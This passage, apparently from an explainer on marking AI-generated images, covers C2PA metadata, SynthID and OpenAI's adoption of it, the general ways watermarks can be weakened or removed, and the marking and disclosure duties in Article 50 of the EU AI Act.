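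Heavy editing can weaken an invisible watermark. Someone can also add noise to a picture and have a diffusion model clean it up, which can erase many watermarks while leaving the scene nearly unchanged. A public detector helps journalists check pictures, but it also lets an attacker keep editing until the detector no longer finds the mark.

OpenAI has gradually combined metadata with invisible watermarks. GPT-4o's images carried C2PA metadata from launch, and OpenAI had an internal tool to help identify them. Images 2.0 added an invisible watermark, and with Images 2.5 OpenAI adopted SynthID for images made through ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its API. A SynthID mark therefore no longer shows that an image came from Google unless the detector also identifies the company.

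OpenAI's use of a competitor's watermark also shows that marking doesn't depend on one company's generator. Both methods can work with diffusion models and native models, but neither is reliable for open-weight generators, because people who run the software themselves can remove the marking step.

Marks can also help measure failure rates. If a regulator collects forbidden pictures that are circulating online, it can use the marks to identify which services made some of them. Tests with invented prompts can't provide this evidence of failures in real use. The count would be too low, because people who spread such pictures have a reason to remove the marks. A mark also can't show whether the person in the picture consented.

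### What does EU law require?

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated pictures in a machine-readable form, so that others can detect them as artificial. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. The duty doesn't cover tools that only assist with standard editing or don't substantially change the user's picture. Under a separate duty, those who use AI to make deepfakes must disclose that the content is artificial, with lighter rules for evidently artistic or satirical work.

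The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for these duties. In May 2026, EU lawmakers reached a political agreement that gave providers of systems already on the market until December 2, 2026 to comply with the marking duty. On that timetable, the extension has just ended for older systems such as Images 2.0 and never applied to systems released after August 2.

The EU AI Act doesn't name C2PA or SynthID. An early draft of the European Commission's voluntary code of practice called for several layers of marking, because no single technique was sufficient. Breaches of Article 50 can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The article doesn't require a provider to explain why it refused to generate an image or to publish how often its safeguards fail.
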